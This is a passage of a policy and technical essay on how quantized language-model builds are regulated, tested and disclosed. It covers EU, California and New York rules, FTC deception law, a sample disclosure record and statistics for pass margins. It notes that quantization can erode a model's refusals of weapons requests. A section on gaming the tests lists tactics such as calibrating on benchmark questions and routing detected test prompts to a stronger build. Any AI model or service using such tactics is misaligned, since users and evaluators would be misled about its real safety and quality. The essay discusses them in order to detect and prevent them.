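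Measure 7.6 requires a new report when something materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, such as a material change in the model's capabilities or "propensities" (its tendencies to behave in certain ways). If the developer makes the change deliberately and plans to release the result, it must finish the new assessment before the release.

A routine 8-bit build probably wouldn't trigger this, while a 4-bit build that had lost most of its refusals could. But the developer may not know which kind of build it has until it runs the tests. The Code requires lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, but the developer largely chooses those points. It can make quantization one of them but isn't clearly required to.

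### Is a quantized build "similarly safe or safer"?

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. For example, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators. In comparisons of this kind, the Code treats each version as a separate model, so a developer could compare a quantized build with its own reference build. Appendix 2.2 has three conditions:

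1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new version to cause systemic harm.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference, including in propensities or safety measures, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

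Most quantized builds would easily meet the benchmark condition, because rounding rarely makes a model more capable. The third condition is harder to meet, since quantization can weaken refusals while leaving capability almost unchanged.

In an invented example, a model's reference build scores 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons. Its 4-bit build scores 59% but refuses only 85% of those requests. The quantized build is slightly less capable, but it answers 15 times as many of the weapons requests.

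Whether this build should pass depends on why the developer considered the reference build safe enough to release. If the model lacked the knowledge to help an attacker even when it complied, the lost refusals may not add much risk. If the developer was relying on those refusals, the build should fail. A host that also filters dangerous requests with separate software would have a stronger case than one that relied on the model alone.

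Losing refusals to quantization may matter less for models with public weights, because anyone can train the refusals out of them. The Code requires safety measures to suit how the developer releases the model and to withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, so a sound safety case for an open model can't depend heavily on refusals. The quantized build could still increase the risk by letting more people run a dangerous model on cheaper hardware.

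A developer who never measured the quantized build's refusals could argue that it knows of no difference and therefore meets the third condition. Under that reading, developers would benefit from not testing. The reading also fits poorly with the words "no other reasonable grounds" and with the Code's requirement for a safety margin that accounts for missing information about the reference model and for measurement error. Given the published results, a developer has good reason to check the refusals of a 4-bit build, or of one with a quantized KV cache, before relying on this exemption. All of this is inference, since the AI Office has published no decision on the point.

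### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer.

A developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include the release date, the languages and types of output supported, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't require developers to state the model's precision or its ordinary benchmark scores.

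The law doesn't define "substantially modified" either, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A company could count every official quantized build as a substantial modification, or none of them. An 8-bit build that behaves almost identically to the original probably wouldn't need a new report under any sensible definition. A build that had become much more willing to help with a biological attack would be more likely to need one, because the law mainly addresses catastrophic risk.

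SB 53 puts no duties on a third-party converter. A "frontier developer" is someone who trains a frontier model and uses enough computation to pass the threshold. The converter in the earlier example used 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, about one 36-billionth of the threshold. A host that only runs the model falls outside the definition for the same reason.

The original developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models. If it claimed that refusals protected every official build while knowing that they had failed in the 4-bit one, California's attorney general might have a case. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

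### Advanced models below the threshold

SB 53 may leave out some of the most capable models altogether. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10²⁶ operations.

If Anthropic counts operations by the statute's method, those models are not frontier models under SB 53, and the law doesn't require a transparency report for them or for their quantized versions, however much quantization changed them. Anthropic may still publish a report voluntarily. The word "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, which would make it a frontier developer, but the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model separately.

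SB 53 counts the compute used for material modifications to an earlier model, so a company that builds one model from another may have to add together the compute used for both. Kaplan's statement doesn't make clear how Anthropic would count compute under the statute in that case.

European law covers more of these models because its threshold is ten times lower. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be below California's threshold but above the EU's, so its developer would have to give the AI Office an assessment of systemic risk. The Commission also counts computation that SB 53 doesn't explicitly mention, such as the computation used to generate private synthetic training data. Kaplan's figure isn't enough to determine how many Claude models fall between the two thresholds.

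### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended version follows SB 53 closely, with the same 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue test for large developers. It requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

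The law will add little about quantization when it takes effect in January 2027. It targets severe harm from the largest models, and a company that only quantizes or hosts someone else's model would most likely fall outside it. The oversight office could eventually clarify how developers should treat modified versions, but until it does, their treatment is equally uncertain in both states.

Federal policy could also affect both laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order doesn't repeal any state law by itself.

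### When a host serves a weaker build

A host that sells access to a model under its usual name but runs a much weaker version may be violating Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something "material", meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the host meant to deceive anyone.

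Nobody appears to have tested this rule on a quantized model. Its likely application depends on what the host told its customers:

| What the host does | Likely view under section 5 (inference) |
| --- | --- |
| Advertises 16-bit weights and serves 4-bit ones | Strong case, because the claim is explicit and false |
| Shows the developer's scores and serves a build that does much worse | Fairly strong case, because customers would think the scores applied |
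| Gives only the model's name and serves a much weaker build | Arguable, depending on what customers expect from the name |
| Gives only the model's name and serves an 8-bit build with no measurable loss | Weak case, because the difference would rarely matter to customers |
| States the precision and the measured loss clearly | Very weak case |

The third row is the most uncertain. A host could argue that customers know providers often quantize models, and that using a model's name doesn't commit the host to a particular precision. The FTC could reply that a reasonable customer expects roughly the performance the model is known for. Both arguments have some merit, but the host's would probably be stronger if the loss were 1 point, and the FTC's if it were 18.

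A customer who chooses a host because its listing promises FP8 has a simpler complaint if the host serves a different format. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, so it wouldn't need separate evidence that customers cared about the precision. A host that lists its precision as "unknown" makes no false claim about the format, but it could still mislead customers with benchmark scores from another build.

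Companies also need evidence for factual claims about performance before they make them. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-writing detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. By the same logic, a company that calls a quantized build "lossless" or "nearly identical" should already have test results that support the phrase for the uses it advertises. A vague claim such as "great quality" is less risky because customers can't easily take it as a measurable fact.

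A private customer would have serious difficulty proving a case, since outside tests can rarely show that quantization caused a difference in a hosted model. The FTC can demand internal records, including server configurations. But customers can't sue under section 5, and the FTC often can't obtain a fine for a first violation.

State consumer laws partly fill that gap. California and New York both allow private lawsuits over deceptive business practices, although the plaintiff usually has to show some loss or injury. Businesses can also sue for breach of contract if the host promised a particular build. A competing host could sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act if it had lost customers because of the false claim.

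These laws give companies a reason to be accurate about precision, but not necessarily to disclose it. A host that says little about its builds makes fewer claims that could be false, so it may face less legal risk than a host that publishes detailed figures and gets one wrong.

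## What a standard disclosure would contain

A useful disclosure would identify a quantized build exactly, explain how the converter made it, list the test conditions, and give each result as a difference from the reference build, with its uncertainty. No existing format covers all of this. Most of the fields would be easy to fill in, because the converter already has the information. The tests take more work, because a tester may need thousands of questions to show that a build has lost less than one point on a benchmark.

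*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. The claims came from research papers, official model pages and vendors' documentation. None stated in advance how large a loss would still count as equivalent, and none came with question-by-question results for the tests behind it. Five gave too little information for any numerical check. The sample is small, and Singh doesn't call any of the claims false.

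Every converter should have to fill in the same fields. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) draws this lesson from the reports that social media companies publish about content removal. Those companies choose what to include, so they can leave out whatever is unfavourable, and readers can't easily compare one platform with another.

### Identity

The record should start with a file hash, which changes if anyone alters a single byte. A file name isn't enough, because a publisher can replace the file and keep the name. Patodiya found that one of the Ollama builds in the census had changed by the time of a later check. Identical files can also have different names. Ollama's broken Phi-3.5-mini file is byte-identical to two Hugging Face uploads with unrelated names, and has the same weights as a third, which differs only in its descriptive data. With a file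 hash, readers could apply a test result for one copy to the identical ones. A second hash that covers only the weights would also match the third upload.

The reference build needs a hash as well, since a model such as Gemma 4 can have more than one unquantized version.

The effective bits per weight should appear beside the precision label. The record should also give the precision and number format of the activations and the KV cache during the tests, since two 8-bit cache formats can have very different effects on refusals. Ferrara recorded which arithmetic the software used in every run, because software can multiply the same weights in 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic.

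### Recipe

The recipe consists of the quantization method, the tool and its version, the mixture of formats, and the calibration data. A converter who used no calibration data should say so, because uncalibrated recipes produced the broken files that Patodiya rebuilt.

The converter should publish the calibration sample itself, or the importance matrix computed from it, because naming the source of the text is not enough. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ builds in eight combinations of model and benchmark, drawing five random samples from the same text source. In five of the eight combinations, the choice of sample alone could reverse which method scored higher.

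The record should include further details for some models and chips. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts, and vLLM's documentation advises using a sample large and varied enough to activate all of them. The converter would have no measurements for any expert the sample did not activate. Habana's *FP8 Calibration and Inference with vLLM* warns that scales measured on one generation of Intel's Gaudi chips may reduce accuracy on another, so the record should name the calibration hardware.

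### Test conditions

Changing the software version can change a study's conclusion. Ferrara first found that, among answers that continued the article, stereotype endorsements rose by 3.5 points in the 2.79-bit Qwen build. When Ferrara reran the build on the same version of llama.cpp as the original, the rise shrank to 2.3 points, below the study's 3-point cutoff.

The chat template can affect scores far more. With a generic template, Patodiya's two DeepSeek files from Hugging Face solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks. With the model's own instruction template, they solved 98 and 101, so the wrong template accounted for most of the failures. The record should include the template or its hash.

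Sampling settings include the temperature, the number of answers per question, whether reasoning was on, and the maximum answer length. In one of Ferrara's tests, 56.6% of the answers from the 2.22-bit Gemma build reached the length limit, so part of the apparent change in behaviour came from answers being cut off.

The disclosure should also describe the scoring method. When Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's text, the same 16-bit model's score on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If an AI model judges the answers, the disclosure should give that model's name and version.

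A tester can also separate the effect of quantization from that of the hardware. AMD's *Model Accuracy Validation Methodology* uses two baselines, the original model and the quantized model run on an ordinary processor. The tester then runs the quantized model on AMD's AI chip. A drop from the first baseline to the second comes from quantization. If the chip's result differs from the second baseline by more than 1%, the cause is the chip or its software.

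### Setting a pass margin

For each test, the record should give the number of questions that only the original model answered correctly and the number that only the quantized build did. Across 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected from public test data, the typical number of changed answers was about five times the net change. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

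A reader can use these counts to run McNemar's test. But finding no significant loss doesn't show that the build is fine, because a test with very few questions would rarely detect a loss, even a real one. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any loss is acceptably small. The tester first declares a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and the build passes only if the results make a larger loss unlikely.

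Let n be the number of questions, f the share of answers that flip and m the margin. When the loss is small, the standard error of the difference in scores is about √(f/n). The build passes if:

measured loss + 1.645 × √(f/n) < m

The 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a build whose true loss equals the margin at 5%. The tester also wants a good build to pass. For a build with no true loss to pass 80% of the time, the margin has to be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Squaring 2.487 gives 6.18, so:

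n = 6.18 × f / m²

If 8% of answers flip, a one-point margin needs 6.18 × 0.08 ÷ 0.01², or about 4,950 questions. A three-point margin needs about 550. With 150 questions, the smallest workable margin is about 5.7 points.

| Share of answers that flip | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 1,850 | 460 | 210 |
| 8% | 4,950 | 1,240 | 550 |
| 13% | 8,030 | 2,010 | 890 |
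| 20% | 12,360 | 3,090 | 1,370 |

These numbers apply when the tester gives both builds the same questions and compares the answers one by one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, for pairs of models on an older public leaderboard, this paired method typically needed less than half as many questions as treating the scores as separate samples. Singh found that it needed only a quarter as many for compressed models and their originals, probably because two builds of one model agree more often than two different models do.

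The numbers also apply only if the build has no true loss. If it has lost one point, a 550-question test with a three-point margin will pass it only about half the time. The tester would need about 1,240 questions to bring its chance of passing back to 80%, because the gap between the true loss and the margin is two points instead of three.

A build can be detectably worse and still be acceptable. The build in the earlier example lost 50 answers and gained 30 out of 1,000, a significant loss by McNemar's test. The measured loss is 2.0 points, with an upper limit of about 3.5, so the build would pass if the margin were four points but fail if it were three.

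Singh uses the same formula for a stricter claim, that two builds differ by less than the margin in either direction, but the formula gives too few questions for that claim. A test of that size would pass two equal builds only about 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% requires a factor of 8.56 instead of 6.18. A one-sided test is enough for capability scores, since few users need protection from a build that scores higher.

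Statistics can't determine what loss is acceptable. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a three-point margin on 542 tasks, justified on the grounds that the allowed loss was smaller than the gain of at least 5.2 points from moving from a 3-billion-weight model to a 7-billion-weight one. This is a sensible way to set a margin because it relates to a choice users face. But the study's verdicts hold only for margins between 2.6 and 3.1 points. After correction for testing several sizes, the 4-bit build of the 3-billion-weight model clearly passed, while two other sizes narrowly missed the 5% level.

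Refusals need a tighter margin. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, a two-point loss triples the number it answers. Few answers flip when a model refuses almost everything, so testing for a one-point margin takes only about 1,240 requests at a 2% flip rate.

A converter who wants to pass many tests also has to allow for chance failures. A harmless build with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising the chance on each test to 98% would raise the overall chance to about 82%, but would require 2.2 times as many questions.

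### A completed record

Heron-12B is an invented model with 12 billion weights, and all the entries below are made up. A real record would include the full hashes.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Build | Heron-12B Q4_K_M |
| Hashes | Whole file: 9c41…e07b. Weights only: 2fd8…61aa |
| Reference build | Heron-12B, 16-bit, revision 3, hash 70be…d913 |
| Effective bits per weight | 8 × 7.20 GB ÷ 12.0 billion = 4.80 |
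| Activations | 16-bit, rounded to 8 bits in some operations |
| KV cache | 8-bit integer for the quantized build, 16-bit for the reference |
| Method and tool | Post-training quantization, llama.cpp release b9500, standard mixture |
| Calibration data | 400 passages of 512 tokens in eight languages and Python; importance matrix published |
| Overlap with test questions | None found in a search for shared 13-word sequences |
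| Runtime and hardware | llama.cpp release b9500, one NVIDIA RTX 4090 |
| Chat template | Heron's own, hash b35c…48f2 |
| Sampling | Temperature 0, one answer per question, reasoning off, limit of 8,192 tokens |
| Scoring | Exact match or program tests; for refusals, a named AI judge checked against 200 human labels |

The converter chose the margins before running the tests. The upper limit is the largest loss that fits the results reasonably well.

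| Test | Questions | Reference | Quantized | Lost / gained | Loss in points (upper limit) | Margin | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 5,000 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 215 / 185 | 0.6 (1.3) | 2 | Pass |
| Coding | 550 | 62.0% | 61.3% | 24 / 20 | 0.7 (2.7) | 3 | Pass |
| Long documents | 300 | 58.0% | 55.0% | 21 / 12 | 3.0 (6.1) | 3 | Not shown |
| Harmful requests refused | 2,000 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 16 / 10 | 0.3 (0.7) | 1 | Pass |
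| Harmless requests answered | 1,000 | 94.0% | 93.5% | 20 / 15 | 0.5 (1.5) | 2 | Pass |
| Open-ended writing in other languages | Not tested | | | | | | |

The results for long documents are inconclusive. The loss isn't statistically significant, so a converter could truthfully write "no significant difference", but the true loss could be as large as six points. At this flip rate, the test needed about 760 questions. A lawyer who wants to summarise contracts should test the build further or choose another.

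The quantized build ran with an 8-bit cache and the reference build with a 16-bit one, so the results include any loss from the cache. Someone who runs the quantized build with a 4-bit cache can't rely on these results.

The last row matters because "not tested" is a valid entry. If the form allowed only results, a converter with no multilingual tests would leave the row out, and readers might not notice.

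### How much to test

Volunteers have made thousands of builds that hardly anyone downloads, and full testing of all of them would be a waste. A reasonable scheme would have three tiers:

| Tier | Builds | Tests | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Every file | Loads correctly, has the right template, passes the 15-task screen, has a perplexity close to the reference build's | None |
| Standard | Official builds and builds that a company recommends | Basic tests, plus knowledge, coding, long documents, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests | 3 points, or 1 for harmful requests |
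| Extended | Widely used builds | Standard tests, plus agent tasks, open-ended writing in several languages, and common KV cache settings | 1 or 2 points for the main uses |

The 15-task screen takes about half a minute per file, but open-ended tests are much slower. Ferrara's took 361 GPU-hours for 15 builds, or about 24 per build, not counting the AI judging.

Any definition of "widely used" would be somewhat arbitrary. A registry could use monthly downloads, but it would have to count them for each build, not for a whole model line as Ollama's pages seem to do. Builds below 3 bits per weight should get open-ended tests even if they have fewer users, because the published losses at that precision are large and short tests often miss them.

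Each additional setting multiplies the number of combinations to test. Suppose a model has 12 quantized formats and its users have four runtimes, three KV cache settings and eight languages, which makes 12 × 4 × 3 × 8 = 1,152 combinations. At 550 questions each, a single kind of test would require about 634,000 answers. That is on the scale of Red Hat's testing of Llama 3.1 and far more than a volunteer could collect.

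A tester could instead start from one standard set-up and change one thing at a time. That takes only 24 runs: 12 for the formats, three for the other runtimes, two for the other cache settings and seven for the other languages. But this method would miss problems that appear only in combination, such as a bug that affects one format in one runtime.

The tiers allow a compromise. The tester could first run the basic screen on all 48 pairs of format and runtime, which would take about 24 minutes of computing and catch the worst combinations. The tester could then run the two most popular builds in two runtimes, with two cache settings and all eight languages, for a total of 64 combinations, or about 35,000 answers.

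Pooling the languages into one 550-question test would be cheaper still, but a good average could hide a serious loss in one language. Small samples for each language don't solve this. Ferrara's multilingual set has 40 prompts per language. With one answer per prompt and 8% of answers flipping, 40 prompts can support a margin of only about 11 points. (Ferrara collected five answers to each, which helps somewhat.)

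### MLPerf's accuracy targets

The closest precedent for such a standard is MLPerf Inference, a set of benchmarks chip and server makers use to compare how fast their machines run AI models. A company could make its machine look faster by quantizing the model so heavily that it worked badly, so MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmarks, sets accuracy targets.

MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists the targets for older rounds. Many of these targets are 99% or 99.9% of a 32-bit reference model's score. Mixtral 8x7B scored 73.78% on GSM8K at 32 bits, so a 99% target allows a loss of about 0.7 points and a 99.9% target allows less than 0.1. The targets are cutoffs without confidence intervals, and a machine whose true score is exactly on the target passes or fails by chance.

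For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, MLCommons (2026) set fixed targets and reduced the effect of chance by asking each question several times:

| Test | Answers per question | Required score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5 | 74.95% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 3 | 84.68% |

MLCommons measures speed on a different task, so it added a check that the model is still accurate in the speed run. It also requires the average answer length to stay within 10% of the reference. The length check would be useful in any disclosure, since some quantized reasoning models write much more than the originals.

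MLPerf also has rules about quantization recipes. In its "closed" division, where companies compete on the same model, they may calibrate a quantized model but not retrain it, as Dell Technologies explained for an earlier round. In the "open" division, they may retrain it but must report the accuracy they achieved.

The rules on documenting the recipe have been harder to settle. In July 2025, the GitHub user nvashutoshd (2025) proposed an exact list of what companies must disclose about calibration and quantization. Another contributor objected that the next deadline was only a week away, and that someone who just switches on FP8 in vLLM may not know how it works. The discussion also raised the problem of companies whose business depends on new quantization methods. The proposal was still open in October 2025.

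Both objections have workable answers. A developer using standard software could name the tool, version and setting, and refer readers to the tool's documentation for the rest. A company with a secret method could withhold it and still publish the test results, which matter more to most users.

MLPerf covers only a few models, and none of the accuracy tests described here measures refusals, bias or performance in other languages. Accuracy is also mainly a condition of entry, and HardverFokusz's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a news report on the September results, compares only speeds. A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, tests a hosted model through its web address, and companies can submit audited results at any time. It could become a good way for hosts to disclose how their models perform, but the measurements MLCommons (2026) described at its launch mostly concern speed.

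### Model cards, component lists and formal standards

Other formats have room for much of the record but don't require it:

| Format | Already has a place for | Lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face model card and metadata | Base model, benchmark scores, free text | Required fields for the recipe, exact reference build and test differences |
| GGUF file | Format of every block of weights, chat template, details of the importance matrix | Test results and conditions |
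| EU documentation form | Version names, file hash, model size | Precision and test scores for each build |
| SPDX 3.0 | File hashes, links between components, training information, performance measures | Specific fields for quantization and for paired results |
| CycloneDX 1.6 | File hashes, ancestors of a component, datasets, scores with confidence intervals | Specific fields for quantization and for paired results |
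| MLPerf Inference | Accuracy relative to a reference, hardware, software | Most models, safety tests, tests of individual downloads |

SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a program's components. Companies use these lists to check, for example, whether a product contains a library with a known security flaw. Both formats now cover AI models. CycloneDX is probably the easier fit, because it can already link a model to its ancestor and store a score with upper and lower limits. A converter could put the remaining fields in custom entries, but if two converters named them differently, software couldn't compare the builds they describe. An agreed list of field names would fix this without a new format.

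Formal standards define some of the number formats. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (2023) covers MXFP4 and related formats, including their block scales and how to convert ordinary numbers into them. Two companies that follow it should mean the same thing by "MXFP4". But the specification doesn't cover how well a model works after conversion.

No standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European standards bodies appears to require separate test results for quantized builds. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 cover how an organisation manages AI risks in general. A company following either one could decide to test its quantized builds, but neither contains a rule on numerical precision. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing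 standards to support the AI Act, mainly for high-risk systems.

For downloadable models, the most practical choice is probably to put the record in the registry's metadata, where users already look, and to copy the identity and recipe fields into the model file so that they stay with it if someone uploads it elsewhere.

### Gaming the tests

A standard disclosure would include the calibration text, so that readers can check whether it contains or resembles the test questions. A converter could calibrate a build on those questions to get a good result. For its v6.1 round, MLCommons required testers to leave the calibration samples out of the accuracy and speed tests, according to a code change by Victor49152 (2026). Calibrating on similar text is harder to judge. It is legitimate to calibrate a mathematics model on mathematics, but the scores may then overstate how well the build does on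 other subjects.

Easy benchmarks also make a quantized build look better than it is. If the reference build answers 97% of the questions correctly, few of its answers are uncertain enough for quantization to change, and the quantized build will pass even if the allowed margin is tight. A standard could require benchmarks on which the reference build scores between about 30% and 80%, and fix the list in advance so that converters can't drop the ones they fail.

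Converters could also choose the margin after seeing the results. Zhuang and colleagues recommend committing beforehand to the number of questions, the assumed flip rate and the error levels. They also recommend publishing the counts of lost and gained answers so that readers can check the assumed flip rate. They could not report these counts for their own experiment because they had not kept the individual answers.

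Fewer questions make a non-inferiority test harder to pass, so running a small test, a common way to avoid finding a loss, doesn't help. Repeating the test, however, does raise the chance of passing. If a build's true loss is exactly at the margin, each new set of questions gives it a 5% chance of passing, and 20 independent attempts give it a 64% chance of passing at least once. The record should therefore state how many versions and test runs the converter tried.

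A tester can hide the loss more subtly by making the reference build perform badly too. If both builds run with the wrong chat template, for example, they may get equally bad scores, and the tester can report no loss. Readers can catch this by comparing the tester's score for the reference build with the developer's published score. The tester should explain any gap, though a gap isn't proof of cheating, as NVIDIA's and Moonshot's different scores for Kimi K3 show.

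Hosts can also recognise test questions and send them to a better build. Since 2019, MLPerf's rules have banned software that detects the benchmark. Keeping the questions secret would make detection harder, but outsiders couldn't then check the answers. A tester could partly solve this by publishing a coded identifier for each secret question and whether each build got it right. Anyone could recalculate the loss and its uncertainty from that list, although they would still have to trust the tester's choice of questions.

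## Who should disclose, and whether it should be required

Requiring whoever makes or runs a build to state its precision is easy to justify, because they already know it. Requiring tests is reasonable for official builds and widely used ones. Requiring a minimum level of quality is much harder to defend, since some users would give up a few points of accuracy for a model that fits on their laptop.

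### Reasons to require disclosure

Users usually can't find out which build of a model they are running. Customers of a host see only the model's output, people who download a file see an imprecise label, and the published scores often belong to another build. As a result, they can get less accurate answers and pay more for them. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* tested GLM 5.2, which its developer Z.AI released in FP8, on two hosts that had quantized it to FP4. The FP4 versions used 6% more tokens per problem, and customers paid for some answers that ran on to the length limit. Because the FP4 hosts charged less per token, a customer who compared only those prices would have picked the more expensive service.

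Opponents of a rule can reply that customers need results more than labels, and that the market already supplies some. OpenRouter publishes benchmark scores for each host. Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, collected its scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash on September 7. These are five of the 32 services:

| Service | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Tool calling (TAU-Bench Airline) |
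| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek (the developer) | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| SiliconFlow | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| Wafer | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| Nebius | 75.6% | 65.3% |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% |

According to Moustafa, the hosts all start from the same weights but choose their own precision and software. A customer with this table would gain little from being told that a host uses FP8, and as Willison noted, precision alone may not predict how well a hosted model works. But the table covers only two benchmarks on one marketplace, and someone who buys directly from a host or downloads a file may have no comparable results. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that market incentives won't produce enough disclosure without regulation. It discusses information about who uses a model and for what, so its argument applies to precision only by analogy.

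Having every user run the same tests is also wasteful. Ferrara's open-ended tests took about 24 GPU-hours per build, so a thousand users repeating them would use about 24,000 GPU-hours to learn the same thing. Popular files very likely have more than a thousand users. Patodiya cites an internet-wide survey that found 155,423 publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a count that leaves out private machines.

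The best argument against a shared test is that users have different needs. A shared test can't show whether a quantized model writes good summaries of a particular hospital's Portuguese notes. But it can identify models that fail for everyone, so the hospital only has to test the others on its notes.

### Objections to a broad duty

Volunteers have made far too many quantized builds for anyone to test them all thoroughly. But the known failures are concentrated in a few kinds of build, so a rule could start there. All seven of the broken files in Patodiya's census were among 48 low-bit builds of models with at most four billion weights. None of the other 257 files met the same definition of failure. Screening just those 48 would take about 24 minutes of computing. (Patodiya noticed the pattern only after testing everything, so it may not hold in other registries.)

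Safety failures show a similar pattern. In Kadadekar's full set of checks, 14 of 45 quantized builds failed. Nine of these were AWQ or GPTQ builds, and five were GGUF builds at 4 bits or below. None of the 16 GGUF builds labeled 5-bit or higher failed. A testing requirement could therefore cover builds at 4 bits or below, although 8-bit builds occasionally get worse at a particular task.

Volunteers also have no testing budget, but a basic check requires almost no money, even without a graphics card. In *Catching broken open-weight quants before they ship*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a 50-prompt check that their small firm runs on an ordinary processor. It takes about five minutes for a 3-billion-weight model and 10 to 12 minutes for a 7-billion-weight one. They have tried it on only four models, and they had deliberately broken the one that failed.

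Safety tests cost more, and there is no good shortcut yet. Kadadekar tested whether four measurements of the models' internal signals and weights could identify the dangerous builds without judging their answers, and none did so reliably. It is fair to ask volunteers how they quantized a model, but much less fair to make them pay for tests of its refusals.

A more serious objection is that test results can be falsely reassuring. In Alfred and Bob's trial, the broken model wrote fluently, didn't repeat itself and had an excellent perplexity of 1.02, but got every factual question wrong. Alfred and Bob had measured perplexity on the model's own output, so a confidently wrong model scored well. Patodiya measured it on Wikipedia text, which is a better check. A registry that published only perplexity would have made the broken model seem to work well.

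Ferrara's results also support this objection, but less than they first seemed to. The study labels builds "selective fail" if they become more biased in open-ended writing while passing all the short tests. No build met that definition, because the three that failed on open-ended writing had also got worse on at least one short test. The 2.79-bit Qwen build passed the short tests, but its endorsements rose among the answers that continued the article and not across all its answers, which Ferrara labels a "conditional rise" rather than a failure. A full set of short tests therefore gives some warning, while a single refusal score could easily miss the problem.

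The best answer to the objection is to publish the results with a list of what nobody tested. Publishing nothing can be just as reassuring, because many users will assume that the original model's scores apply to the quantized version.

A duty that applies only to official quantized builds might lead developers to publish fewer of them. Users would then rely on builds by volunteers, who know less about the model. The worry is plausible because some decisions to release a model are close. Ryan Lee of the Chinese developer MiniMax wrote on the Hugging Face page for the company's M2.7 model that some colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all, and that a backlash over the licence would make the next release harder to argue for. Legal liability could well be a stronger deterrent than public criticism.

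Legislators could reduce this risk by penalising developers for false statements but not for honestly reporting poor results, such as a five-point loss. Developers also have their own reasons to publish good official builds. Lee, for example, complained that users blamed MiniMax when other companies served badly quantized versions of its models.

### Duties that follow knowledge and control

A sensible rule would ask each party to state what it knows and to test what it controls:

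| Party | Should state | Should test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Which build its scores belong to, and the precision and recipe of its official builds | Its official quantized builds against the reference build |
| Converter | Source weights, recipe, calibration data, and what it has not tested | That the file works; more if it is a company that recommends the build |
| Registry | Effective bits per weight and the result of its own check | Basic function, starting with low-bit files |
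| Host | Precision of the weights and KV cache, and the date of each change | Its service against a trusted copy, after each change |

The developer has the original test questions, the model's answers to them and usually a set of refusal tests, so it can compare two builds of the model for far less than an outsider would spend. The converter may be the only one who knows which calibration text was used to make a file. A registry can run the same program on every upload. Only the host can see what its servers are running.

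Some organisations have several roles. A registry that makes its own conversions, as Ollama has, should also meet a converter's duties. A developer that sells access to its model should also meet a host's duties for that service.

In European law, the first question is whether a modified model counts as a new one. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that it isn't always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply with the AI Act, and suggests settling the matter by contract. That can work between a developer and a large host, but a volunteer who downloads open weights doesn't negotiate a contract. Quantization uses too little computation to reach the Commission's threshold for a new model, so the more likely problem is that nobody has to document a third party's quantized build.

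### A volunteer's 2-bit file

Suppose a volunteer uploads a 2-bit build of a 3-billion-weight coding model. Under this scheme, the volunteer fills in a short form, naming the source weights and the quantization tool, stating whether they used an importance matrix, and entering "not tested" for everything else. The registry calculates the effective bits per weight and runs its 15-task check.

If the file fails the check, the registry withholds it and suggests a calibrated version. Otherwise, the registry publishes it with a note that the check covered only short programming tasks. The volunteer doesn't have to test refusals or bias. The registry could add a standard warning to every build below 3 bits, because many published tests at that precision found large losses. Some good builds would carry the warning too, which seems acceptable at that precision.

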